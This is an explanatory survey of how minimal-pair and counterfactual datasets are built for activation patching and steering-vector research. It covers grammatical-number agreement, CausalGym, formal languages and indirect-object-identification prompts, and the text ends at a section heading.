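# Minimal-pair datasets for testing interpretability and activation-steering methods

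## What a minimal pair is and what it does inside a language model

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one property and match in everything else. For example, "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. An English speaker expects "is" after the first and "are" after the second. A language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, should predict the same verbs.

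Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models compute their outputs, collect hundreds or thousands of these pairs into datasets. They run a model on both members of a pair and compare the numbers it computes while making its prediction. The comparison helps them find where the model represents a property such as grammatical number, and score other methods for locating it. It also yields vectors that researchers can add to the model's internal state to change its output, a technique called activation steering.

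Linguists used minimal pairs before language models existed. In phonology, a minimal pair is two words, such as "pat" and "bat", that differ in one sound and in meaning, which shows that the language treats the two sounds as distinct. In syntax, linguists similarly change one element of a sentence and ask native speakers whether the result is still acceptable. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) traces these acceptability judgments back to Noam Chomsky's 1957 work.

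### Pairs that test grammar and pairs that allow interventions

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, brought the method to neural networks. They gave a network the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and had it predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. "Cabinet" makes the task harder because a network that matched the verb to the most recent noun, rather than to the subject "keys", would predict a singular verb such as "is". They use the term "attractor" for a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject.

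Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, turned the comparison into a general test. One of their pairs is "The author laughs" and "\*The author laugh", where the asterisk marks the unacceptable sentence. The model is given "The author" and passes if it assigns "laughs" a higher probability than "laugh". The test uses relative probability because no fixed cut-off could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities cannot sum to more than one, so most of them must be extremely improbable. Comparing the probabilities of a single word does not work for every pair, so Marvin and Linzen compare the probabilities of complete sentences. For example, "No students have ever lived here" and "\*Most students have ever lived here" differ in their first word, but the error only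 appears at "ever".

A minimal pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence is called a grammaticality pair. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) explains that the pair has to be minimal because length and rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not it is grammatical. Probability can stand in for acceptability only if length and wording are controlled, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "\*The cats annoys Tim".

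Grammaticality pairs measure what a model prefers, but not how it arrives at the preference or which of its parts are responsible. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) gives this limit as the reason for looking inside the model by intervening. Intervening means changing some of the model's internal numbers during a run and observing what happens to the prediction.

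A grammaticality pair, such as "The author near the senators is" and "\*The author near the senators are", is unsuitable for experiments that exchange activations between two runs. The models in question read from left to right, and the two sentences are identical up to the verb, so the activations are identical too. This leaves nothing to exchange at the point where the model chooses the verb. The activations differ after the verb, but by then one run contains an error. The model may react to the error itself, and there is no correct continuation against which to check an intervention.

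Interventions therefore need a counterfactual pair: two acceptable inputs that call for different continuations. Finlayson and colleagues obtain one by replacing the subject with the same noun in the other number, "author" with "authors". Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, start from an existing collection of grammar tests that groups sentences in fours:

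- The author near the senators is good.
- \*The author near the senators are good.
- \*The authors near the senator is good.
- The authors near the senator are good.

Researchers take the two acceptable sentences, give them the same second noun, and cut each one off before the verb, which becomes the expected answer. This produces the pair "The author near the senators" (answer "is") and "The authors near the senators" (answer "are"). Both inputs are ordinary English with answers known in advance.

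In the original group of four, the acceptable sentences differ in both nouns, because "senators" becomes "senator" when "author" becomes "authors". A part of the model that tracked only the number of the latest noun would then differ between the runs just as reliably as a part that tracked the number of the subject. The latest noun's number would be a confound, a property that changes together with the intended one, so that a researcher may mistake its effect for the intended one's. Holding "senators" fixed removes that confound, with one small drawback. "Senators" is an attractor after "author" but not after "authors", so the two inputs still differ in whether their nouns match in number. This difference is unavoidable when only the subject's number changes, so even this textbook pair is minimal only with respect to a chosen list of properties.

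Many datasets use even looser pairs, called contrast pairs, which are two inputs on opposite sides of some property or behaviour, whatever else differs between them. Minimal pairs are the strict case of contrast pairs. "The author near the senators" and "My old friends" contrast in number, but they also differ in length, vocabulary and the presence of a second noun.

### Tokens, activations and logits

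A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each token's vector. An activation is the vector that some part of the model computes at one token.

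The most useful activation for present purposes is the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two kinds of parts that do the adding. Attention heads fetch information from the current token and the tokens before it. Feed-forward blocks process one token at a time. If $x_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, then

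$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. For a minimal pair only two of them matter, and the usual summary is the logit difference, the score for one answer minus the score for the other. Softmax divides every exponentiated score by the same total, which cancels when one probability is divided by another:

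$$\text{logit}(\textit{is}) - \text{logit}(\textit{are}) = \log \frac{P(\textit{is})}{P(\textit{are})}.$$

A positive value means that the model prefers "is", and zero means that it is indifferent between the two.

We can now follow the subject's number through the model. At "The", the activations are identical in both runs because no token can receive information from later ones. At "author" and "authors", they differ from the start because the tokens differ. The words "near", "the" and "senators" are the same in both runs, so any difference in their activations must have come from the subject through attention. The prediction depends on the residual stream at "senators", so information about the subject has to arrive there by the last layer.

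Arora and colleagues conclude from this layout that the residual stream is a bottleneck. The information can affect the output only if, in every layer, at least one token's residual stream holds it. If each of the five words is a single token, a model with 32 layers therefore has only 5 × 32 = 160 places to search.

### Copying an activation and subtracting one

To find out which of these places matter, researchers copy an activation from one run into the other. The input whose run they alter is the base input, and the input that supplies the replacement is the source input. Let "The author near the senators" be the base and "The authors near the senators" the source. The procedure, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay it out, goes as follows:

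1. Run the model on the source input and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the base input, but at one chosen layer and token overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Let the model compute everything that comes after that point, and read off the logits for "is" and "are".
4. Repeat for the other places of interest.

If the model now favors "are" even though its input still contains "author", the copied vector carried the subject's number in a form that the rest of the model uses. If nothing changes, either the vector did not carry the number or later parts of the model did not depend on the number at that location. Most results fall between those of the two unaltered runs, so researchers measure the size of the shift as well as which word the model favors.

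This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda list other names for it, including causal tracing and resample ablation. They call the base the "destination".

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the logic with arithmetic in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two at some internal location before adding the third. The base input is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the suspicion is right, copying the activation at that location from the source run into the base run replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis therefore predicts a specific output that neither input gives on its own, and such predictions must hold for every choice of inputs.

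Geiger and colleagues contrast patching with probing, which trains a separate classifier to predict a property from the activations. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, whereas patching shows what the network does with the information.

The format has changed little since. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) studies three constructions across fifteen languages with pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", or in Italian "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola". Chinese has no grammatical number, so it is not tested on that construction.

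The other operation is subtraction. Write $h(b)$ for the activation at some layer and token in the base run, and $h(s)$ for the activation at the same place in the source run. The difference vector is

$$d = h(s) - h(b).$$

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (0.5, 2, −1) in the base run and (0.5, −1, −1) in the source run. Then $d$ is (0, −3, 0). The values the two runs share cancel, leaving a direction from singular to plural.

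Adding the difference vector $d$ to $h(b)$ gives exactly $h(s)$, so for the pair it came from, it has the same effect as patching. A researcher can learn more by adding $d$ to the activations on other inputs, for example while the model reads "The pilot", to see whether the prediction moves towards a plural verb. A vector used in this way is called a steering vector.

A single difference, however, also contains whatever is peculiar to "author" and "authors", such as how often each form occurs in print. Researchers therefore usually average over many examples. The difference-in-means is the average activation on one side minus the average on the other:

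$$d_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h(s_k) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h(b_k).$$

Here every source input is plural and every base input is singular. With $N$ matched pairs, the formula gives the average of the $N$ individual differences, and the peculiarities of single nouns tend to average out. The formula also works on unmatched groups of singular and plural inputs, but then the vector also includes any other average difference between the groups.

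Copying and subtracting can also be combined. Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along a direction, or within a subspace of several directions, with the matching part of the source activation. It trains the direction or subspace so that this replacement makes the model produce the source input's answer.

### What a pair holds fixed

The choice of pair determines what either operation can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations simultaneously encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablation, which here means setting an activation to zero, disturbs the output if the activation matters for any of these pieces of information. Patching lets the researcher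 change one piece and keep the others.

| One input | Other input | What changes | What patching locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | the landmark | parts that handle the landmark and recall facts about it |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | the language | where the model stores the language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | the question | the part that selects which fact to recall |

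Some of these pairs are stricter than others. Replacing "city" with "country" changes one word, while the Italian version changes every word and keeps only the meaning. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre changes one name, but it also changes everything the model associates with that name, from the city to the kind of building.

A minimal pair cannot reveal how a model processes what the two inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these inputs finds the parts of the model that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. It misses any part that registers that the answer must be a country, or that the sentence is about a political leader, because such a part does the same thing in both runs. Similarly, the pair about the author and the senators can reveal where a model stores whether the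 subject is singular or plural, but not how it predicts that a verb comes next, since both inputs call for one.

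## How pairs are built for grammar tasks

Methods such as DAS need hundreds of pairs for each grammatical property, and more pairs to test the results. Researchers therefore generate pairs from templates, which are sentence frames with slots and a list of words for each slot. Marvin and Linzen generated their test sentences this way in 2018, but as grammaticality pairs. Interventions need counterfactual pairs, so researchers have to convert the older tests first, as they did to produce CausalGym.

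### From SyntaxGym to CausalGym

The four sentences about the author and the senators come from SyntaxGym, a collection of English grammar tests that Gauthier and colleagues released in 2020. Each SyntaxGym test suite covers one grammatical feature and contains several items. An item is one sentence in several versions, called conditions, so these four sentences are the four conditions of one item. All items in a suite have the same regions in the same order. In this suite, the regions are the subject, a preposition, a second noun, the verb and the rest of the sentence.

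Arora and colleagues could not use these items as they stood. Half of the sentences in the agreement suite are ungrammatical, and no suite has as many as 50 items, whereas they wanted 400 training examples and 100 test examples for each task. Their conversion works as follows:

1. Keep the two grammatical conditions of each item. End both sentences before the verb, which becomes the expected answer.
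2. Turn each region into a slot, and collect the words that fill it across all items of the suite.
3. Remove by hand any option that would lead to a doubtful sentence.
4. Sort the options in the slot that matters into types, here singular and plural. Each type has its own answer.
5. Draw two different types, one for the base input and one for the source input, and fill the slot that matters with an option of each type.
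6. For every other slot, draw one option and use it in both inputs.

The second step solves the shortage of items. Because the regions come in the same order in every item, a subject from one item can precede a preposition from another. For example, a suite of 20 items with different words in three regions would allow 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations.

Suppose that the draw gives singular for the base input and plural for the source input. The pair then comes together like this:

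| Slot | Base input | Source input | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed word | The | The | the template |
| subject | guard | guards | one option of each type |
| preposition | behind | behind | one draw for both inputs |
| fixed word | the | the | the template |
| second noun | managers | managers | one draw for both inputs |
| answer | is | are | the type of the subject |

The result is "The guard behind the managers", with the answer "is", and "The guards behind the managers", with the answer "are".

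The sampling in the fifth step, as Arora and colleagues describe it, could draw "guard" for one input and "authors" for the other. The two inputs would then differ in who they are about as well as in number, although the examples printed in the paper all keep the same noun and change only its number. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) re-pair the inputs of CausalGym's six number tasks so that only the subject's number differs. As a control, they use pairs in which the noun changes but its number stays the same.

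Arora and colleagues sample 200 training pairs for each task, then add each pair again with base and source swapped, giving 400 examples per task. Swapping them makes both answers equally common. It also makes the comparison between methods fairer, since DAS trains on pairs while a method such as difference-in-means only needs inputs sorted by type.

BLiMP would have offered far more material, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, but only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. For example, a researcher can keep "The cats annoy Tim" but not its partner, "\*The cats annoys Tim", and the pair doesn't include the grammatical singular version, "The cat annoys Tim". SyntaxGym's agreement items vary the subject and the verb independently, so they include both grammatical sentences.

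Arora and colleagues dropped two of SyntaxGym's 33 suites during the conversion. Both test center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated". The ungrammatical version swaps the two verbs, so each item has only one grammatical sentence and lacks a second to pair with it. They also merged six suites on reflexives, which had separate versions for masculine and feminine pronouns, into three. That left 28 tasks, to which they added a new one on the gender of pronouns.

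### The range of grammatical contrasts

The 29 tasks cover much more than the number of a verb. The following pairs show some of the variety:

| Contrast | One input and its answer | The other input and its answer |
|---|---|---|
| number of the verb | The guard that the customers hated → is | The guards that the customers hated → are |
| number of a reflexive | The farmer that the actors loved embarrassed → himself | The farmers that the actors loved embarrassed → themselves |
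| negative polarity item | No athlete that loved the ministers has landed → any | The athlete that loved the ministers has landed → some |
| filler-gap dependency | I know that the uncle grabbed → him | I know what the uncle grabbed → . |
| garden path | While the students dressed, the comedian → was | While the students dressed the comedian → for |

Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negative or similar context. "No athlete" provides that context, but "The athlete" does not. The relative clause "that loved the ministers" separates the negation from the position where the polarity item would appear, just as "near the senators" separates a subject from its verb.

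In a filler-gap dependency, a question word at the front of a clause leaves a gap where it would otherwise have stood. In "I know what the uncle grabbed", "what" is the object of "grabbed", so the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "what", the verb still needs an object. A garden-path sentence is one that readers are likely to parse wrongly at first. Without a comma between "the students dressed" and "the comedian", the comedian seems to be the person the students dressed. The comma makes "the comedian" the subject of a new clause.

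Some of these answers are stricter than others. "The guards that the customers hated is" breaks a rule of English. "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed any" does too, but a sentence about "No athlete" could still continue with "some". The task therefore requires only that the model favor "any" over "some" more strongly after "No" than after "The", or that it switch between them. The inputs are also less closely matched here, because replacing "No" with "The" removes the negation and also changes whether the sentence refers to a particular athlete.

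### Choosing the nouns

An attractor shows whether a model matches the verb to the subject or to the closest noun. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) point out that in most sentences the closest noun is the subject, so a model could follow either rule and rarely make a mistake.

When both inputs in a pair have the same second noun, agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the closest noun give different verbs in one of the inputs. For example, a model that follows the closest noun answers "are" after both "The guard behind the managers" and "The guards behind the managers". It scores 50%, and patching between its two runs would show little, because its answer doesn't depend on the subject.

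Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, turned the number of attractors into a setting that they could vary. Their template is

$$\text{The [adjective] [subject]} \;\{\text{[preposition] the [attractor]}\}^{n}\; \text{[verb]}, \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, 3.$$

With two attractors, the sentences have the form "The tiny dog near the tables behind the chairs jumps". The word lists contain 25 adjectives, 40 subjects, 88 attractors and 180 pairs of verb forms. Studdiford and Misra sample 700 sentence pairs from these lists for each value of $n$, or 2,800 in total. The two sentences in each pair are identical up to the verb, so these are grammaticality pairs. For interventions, Studdiford and Misra match a singular prompt with its plural counterpart.

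The two models tested became less accurate as the number of attractors increased. A set that varies the number of attractors is more informative than a single template, because a method that locates number only in sentences without attractors may have found the number of the most recent noun rather than that of the subject.

The choice of subject nouns also matters, because models handle common words better than rare ones. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, sorted grammaticality pairs from BLiMP and two other collections by the average frequency of their content words. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) chose the right sentence in 96% of the agreement pairs with frequent words and 71% of those with rare words. For relative clauses, it scored 89% and 41%, the latter worse than guessing. A difference in accuracy between two grammatical tasks may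 therefore reflect a difference in their vocabularies.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sorts 696 singular-plural noun pairs into bands by frequency before building any minimal pairs. Every prompt uses the template "The *subject* near the *attractor*", with "is" and "are" as the answers. Because rare words tend to be longer, the paper keeps only 117 noun pairs in each of the low, medium and high bands, chosen so that all three have the same distribution of word length in letters.

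This sorting did not remove the difference in frequency between singulars and plurals. The bands are based on the singular's frequency, and the plural of the same noun usually falls about one band lower. This affects every dataset that pairs English singular nouns with their plurals. Averaging over many pairs removes what is peculiar to a single noun such as "author", but not a difference that runs in the same direction in most pairs. A difference-in-means vector from singular to plural may therefore include a shift from more common to rarer words.

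Invented nouns avoid this problem. Studdiford and Misra worked with two models from Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images as well as text. They added two new words, written as "wug" and "wugs". Each word enters the model only as a new vector in its vocabulary, not as a spelling, and the vector starts from random values in the range typical of real nouns. They then trained these two vectors on 15 examples each and left the rest of the model unchanged.

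In one version, the text showed whether the word was singular or plural, as in "The wug shook its tail before running away" and "The wugs shook their tails before running away". In the other, the captions were the same for both words, and only the picture showed whether there was one creature or several. When the new words replaced the subjects of the test sentences, both models chose the right verb more often than chance at every number of attractors, though less often than with real nouns. The models had equally little exposure to both words, and in the picture version neither word had ever appeared beside a verb that showed its number, so familiar combinations such as "dogs bark" cannot explain the result. The evidence comes from two models of one family, with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

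### Choosing the answers

The simplest design uses the same two answers for every pair, such as "is" and "are". Both are common words and single tokens, so a researcher can compute their logit difference from one prediction.

When every pair contrasts the same two answers, such as "is" and "are", a method applied near the end of the model can succeed by finding whatever raises the score of "are" over "is", without finding grammatical number in general. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined the last activation before the output in such tasks and found that the direction that most strongly moves the logit difference is almost identical for every pair. A researcher who tests only with "is" and "are" cannot distinguish this direction from one that represents the plural.

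A larger pool of verbs makes it possible to test whether a result is tied to particular words. Studdiford and Misra use 180 pairs of single-token verbs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, put about 1,100 verb pairs into Marvin and Linzen's templates. Boguraev and colleagues train on a fixed pair of answers but also test on the same contexts with different grammatical answers. The effects largely carried over, which suggests that what they had found was not tied to the original words.

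Pairs with rare verbs are hard to score because researchers compare the probabilities of the two forms, and the comparison means little when both are tiny. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "The dogs that the cat sees". Pythia-70m, a small model, assigns the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the right form "shoot" 0.00005. By this comparison, the model makes an agreement error, but it gives both words very little probability. The paper therefore scores a patch by the change in the ratio of the two forms' probabilities and lowers the score for other changes to the model's output.

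In many languages, few answers are single tokens. To build agreement pairs in 29 languages despite this, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) uses only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token. Each prompt is a translation of the pattern "Conjugation of the verb ... in present tense", followed by a pronoun and the verb. For example, a tokenizer might split Spanish "hablo" (I speak) into "habl" and "o", and "habla" (she speaks) into "habl" and "a". Both prompts can then end in "habl", after "yo" in one and "ella" in the other, so the model only has to choose between "o" and "a".

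This design does not work in languages whose verbs do not change form to agree with the subject. In Chinese, both pronouns take the same verb form, so there is no second answer whose score can be subtracted. For these languages, Gidi and colleagues measure how much a patch raises the score of the shared answer. This can show that the patched part of the model helps predict the verb, but not that it carries information about agreement.

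Gidi and colleagues' prompts are also far from ordinary sentences, as they acknowledge. They chose the wording because it made correct forms most probable and kept the tokens of both inputs in the same positions. The overlap they report between languages could partly reflect how models recite conjugation tables.

### Aligning the inputs and checking the model

Patching copies an activation from one run to the same position in another, so positions in the two prompts must correspond. The simplest way to ensure this is to use only prompts of equal length. Every prompt in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has six tokens, including the start-of-text token.

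CausalGym accepts inputs of different lengths. Arora and colleagues divide each input into a list of spans, match the spans by their order regardless of how many tokens each contains, and intervene at the last token of each span. If a tokenizer keeps "guard" whole but splits "guards" into "guard" and "s", the activation at "guard" in one run is matched with the activation at "s" in the other. The last token is a sensible choice because it is the only one that can draw on the whole span. However, the extra token shifts every later word in that run by one position, and models also represent position.

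Boguraev and colleagues instead pool the activations across a span of tokens. In their fifteen languages, two slots can also merge into one token. In French, for example, "que" and "il" contract to "qu'il", so the researchers test the interventions for both slots at the merged token. German and Dutch put the verb of an embedded clause at the end, where it does not line up with the English verb, so the researchers leave the verb's position out of the analysis for filler-gap pairs in those two languages.

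A well-aligned pair is of little use if the model cannot solve the task. On CausalGym, where guessing would give 50%, the average accuracy of the Pythia models rises from 62% at 14 million parameters to 89% at 6.9 billion. The smallest model chooses correctly between "ever" and "never" in only 38% of the pairs with a subject relative clause, compared with 84% for the next larger model, which has 31 million parameters. Patching the smallest model on this task would reveal little about how models handle negation.

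Arora and colleagues report these accuracies and keep all the tasks. Boguraev and colleagues train only on items that the model answers correctly. This removes few items, because their models reach at least 90% accuracy on 115 of 128 templates. Gidi and colleagues drop every prompt that the model answers incorrectly, then every combination of model and language with fewer than 50 prompts left, which leaves 29 of 34 languages. Strict filtering gives cleaner experiments, but the results then describe only how a model produces correct answers.

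Test pairs must also differ from training pairs, and datasets vary in how strictly they enforce this. Arora and colleagues resample any test sentence that already appeared in training, but the same nouns can appear in both sets, so a method could benefit from what it learned about specific nouns such as "guard". In Studdiford and Misra's dataset, no subject, attractor or verb pair appears in both sets, so a direction that works on the test set has to apply to nouns and verbs that weren't used to find it.

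### Languages generated from a grammar

Researchers can invent a language, train a small model on it from scratch, and build their pairs in that language. This lets them control how often plurals occur and what else the model learns about a word, which they cannot do with English sentences.

The usual tool is a probabilistic context-free grammar, which Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, also use to generate text. Such a grammar consists of words, placeholders and rules for replacing the placeholders, each with a probability. A program begins with a start symbol and keeps replacing placeholders at random until only words remain. A small grammar for matched brackets of two kinds could have three rules:

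$$S \to (\,S\,)\,S \;\;[0.2], \qquad S \to \{\,S\,\}\,S \;\;[0.2], \qquad S \to \text{nothing} \;\;[0.6].$$

One possible derivation is

$$S \;\Rightarrow\; (\,S\,)\,S \;\Rightarrow\; (\,\{\,S\,\}\,S\,)\,S \;\Rightarrow\; (\,\{\,\}\,).$$

The first two steps each have a probability of 0.2. In the last step, three placeholders each disappear with a probability of 0.6, so the whole string has a probability of 0.2² × 0.6³, or about 0.009.

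A minimal pair in this language is "( { }" and "{ { }". The next closing bracket must be ")" in the first and "}" in the second, and the inner brackets separate the opening bracket from its partner as an attractor separates a subject from its verb. The two bracket rules have the same probability, so neither input is rarer than the other. However, the inner brackets match the outer one in kind only in the second input, just as "senators" matches "authors" but not "author" in number. A researcher can balance this by using "( )" as the inner pair half of the time.

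*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) uses a bracket language of this kind, prefix arithmetic, and a fragment of English with only subjects, verbs and objects. The models have two layers and 128 numbers in each token's vector. More than 99% of the strings they generate are valid, which serves the same purpose as the accuracy check on English pairs. The grammar assigns every token a known role, so researchers can check an SAE's features against those roles.

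Researchers can also vary the training text, which they can't do with a commercial model. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) generates strings from a probabilistic automaton, a set of states linked by transitions that each have a probability. In the deterministic version, every string corresponds to exactly one path through the states. Researchers can therefore sample a training set in which, for instance, one symbol occurs exactly $N$ times, and test how the model's behavior depends on $N$.

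Hobbs and McCoy apply the same idea to a miniature English with 40 nouns and 40 verbs. In training sentences such as "the singer by the dancer sings", all nouns have the same number, so the text fits both agreement with the subject and agreement with the closest noun. Hobbs and McCoy vary how well a verb predicts its subject. Each verb has 30 possible subjects in training, and the probability of the $r$-th most common one is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$, all 30 are equally likely, while at $\alpha = 1.4$, the most common one accounts for about 40% of the verb's sentences. The other 10 nouns never appear with that verb in training, so they can be used to test new combinations of familiar words.

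The test pairs separate the two rules, as in "By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades" and the same sentence ending in "trade". Models agreed reliably with the subject when $\alpha$ was near 1.4, but not when the subjects were almost random or almost fixed. The sentence templates were the same throughout, so knowing the grammar behind a text isn't enough to tell which rule a model has learned from it, and the pairs are needed even for an invented language.

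These languages are much less realistic than natural ones. In Hobbs and McCoy's experiment, the model receives each word as a single token with no spelling, so it has no access to the plural "-s" that English readers see. Their models are also small, with about 1.6 million parameters. A method that recovers the agreement rule there may still fail in a model trained on ordinary text, where words can be split into several tokens, word frequencies are uneven, and the same activations encode thousands of other properties.

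## How pairs are built for names and pronouns

In an agreement pair, a single word shows the property that changes, such as "guard" or "guards". In a sentence about several people, the right continuation can instead depend on who did what, which researchers can change by swapping the names. The best-known task of this kind is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The next word should be "Mary", because John is the giver and Mary is the only other person mentioned.

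A model can solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, that together do roughly this. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group of heads away from "John". The third group then copies the remaining name into the output.

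Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the recipient a higher score than the giver in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high for the recipient as for the giver.

Researchers still use the task with this small model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary only in controlled ways, and earlier work describes the mechanism. The model also gets some prompts wrong, which was necessary for a study of failures.

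### Choosing the second input

A researcher can choose among many second inputs, since there are two names and three places to put them. The table adapts the IOI alternatives from Heimersheim and Nanda and from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). The base input has "Mary and John" in its first clause and "John" as the giver, and its answer is "Mary".

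| Change | Names in the first clause | Giver | Answer | What stays the same | What patching can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| other names | Alice and Bob | Bob | Alice | the second name is repeated and the first is the answer | where the model represents the names themselves |
| roles exchanged | Mary and John | Mary | John | the first clause | parts that carry the answer, as a name or as a position |
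| order exchanged | John and Mary | John | Mary | the giver and the answer | parts that carry the position of the answer |
| order and roles exchanged | John and Mary | Mary | John | the answer is the first name | parts that carry the name of the answer |
| repeated name replaced by a third | Mary and John | Bob | none | the first clause | parts that depend on a name occurring twice |
| all names changed | Alice and Bob | Charlie | none | the sentence template | every part that the task involves |

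Exchanging the roles gives the strictest pair by number of words changed, since only one word differs, but it changes two properties of the answer. The answer is "Mary", the first name in the sentence, in the base input and "John", the second name, in the other. If patching between these inputs changes the output, the activation could have carried either the name or its position.

The other exchanges separate the two. Suppose that a researcher copies an activation from each source input into the base run. The two hypotheses predict these outputs:

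| Source input | If the activation carries the position of the answer | If it carries the name |
|---|---|---|
| roles exchanged (answer: John, second name) | John | John |
| order exchanged (answer: Mary, second name) | John | Mary |
| both exchanged (answer: John, first name) | Mary | John |

In the middle row, both unaltered runs end in "Mary", but an activation that carries "the second name" should make the base run end in "John", because John is second there. As with the network that adds three numbers, the hypothesis predicts an output that neither input gives on its own. Mueller and colleagues use these three exchanges to test methods that claim to find such a property in the activations. The distinction matters in practice because Wang and colleagues report that the heads that detect the repetition signal it by writing the position of the repeated name.

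The last two changes in the longer table leave no correct answer, because no name occurs twice. They help find everything the repetition affects, though they are not counterfactual pairs in the strict sense. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring what each part does. They recommend changing everything the explanation mentions to confirm that a proposed set of parts is complete. For IOI, this means changing all the names.

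### How the second input defines the task

Mueller and colleagues point out that the second input largely defines the task. Suppose it replaces Mary with a random name, as in "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Its answer is "Alice", so the logit difference compares "Mary" with "Alice". Because Alice does not appear in the base input, a model could pass by favoring any name in the input over one that is absent. It could even score "John" higher than "Mary", and the logit difference would not show the error.

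When the roles are exchanged, the comparison is between "Mary" and "John", which both appear in the base input, so the model has to use the fact that John is mentioned twice. The choice also affects patching. With the random name, John is the repeated name in both inputs, so any activation that records only this repetition is the same in both runs, and copying it changes nothing. The heads that detect the repetition would seem irrelevant, although the model needs them to solve the task as most people understand it.

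A test can also require the model to produce "Mary" outright, rather than only rank it above "John". Mueller and colleagues tested four models this way. GPT-2 small produced the right name on 92% of the prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the four, on only 71%. This test counts sensible continuations such as "his" as errors, which a comparison of the two names would not, so the lower score does not show that Llama confuses Mary with John. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small almost always gave the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's, but the recipient's probability averaged only 49%.

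Wang and colleagues had a similar concern, so they used sentences with three unrelated names as their second inputs. They wanted to switch off parts of the model by replacing activations with an average over many sentences, which keeps what the sentences have in common and removes what varies. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that some name occurs twice, which helps with the task. Averaging over sentences with three different names removes that information. They took a separate average for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

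Wang and colleagues call these sentences "ABC", after the three names. Mueller and colleagues use the same label for inputs that replace only the repeated name and keep the other two. Two papers that report patching with "ABC" inputs may therefore have changed different parts of the input.

MIB fixes the second inputs in advance to make results comparable. Each IOI prompt comes with the same eight alternatives, made by exchanging names, replacing them, or both. Mueller and colleagues built the prompts from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. They kept only names that are a single token for every model in the benchmark, checking this with the prompt "I am" followed by the name. This keeps positions aligned between the two inputs when one name replaces another.

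They report 40,000 prompts, with 10,000 each for training, validation, a public test and a private test, but their table of split sizes lists only 1,000 for each test. The private test uses names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data, and researchers can only submit their results to be scored on it. A method that has only learned where the model represents "Mary" and "John" should therefore do badly on the private test.

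### Names that determine a pronoun

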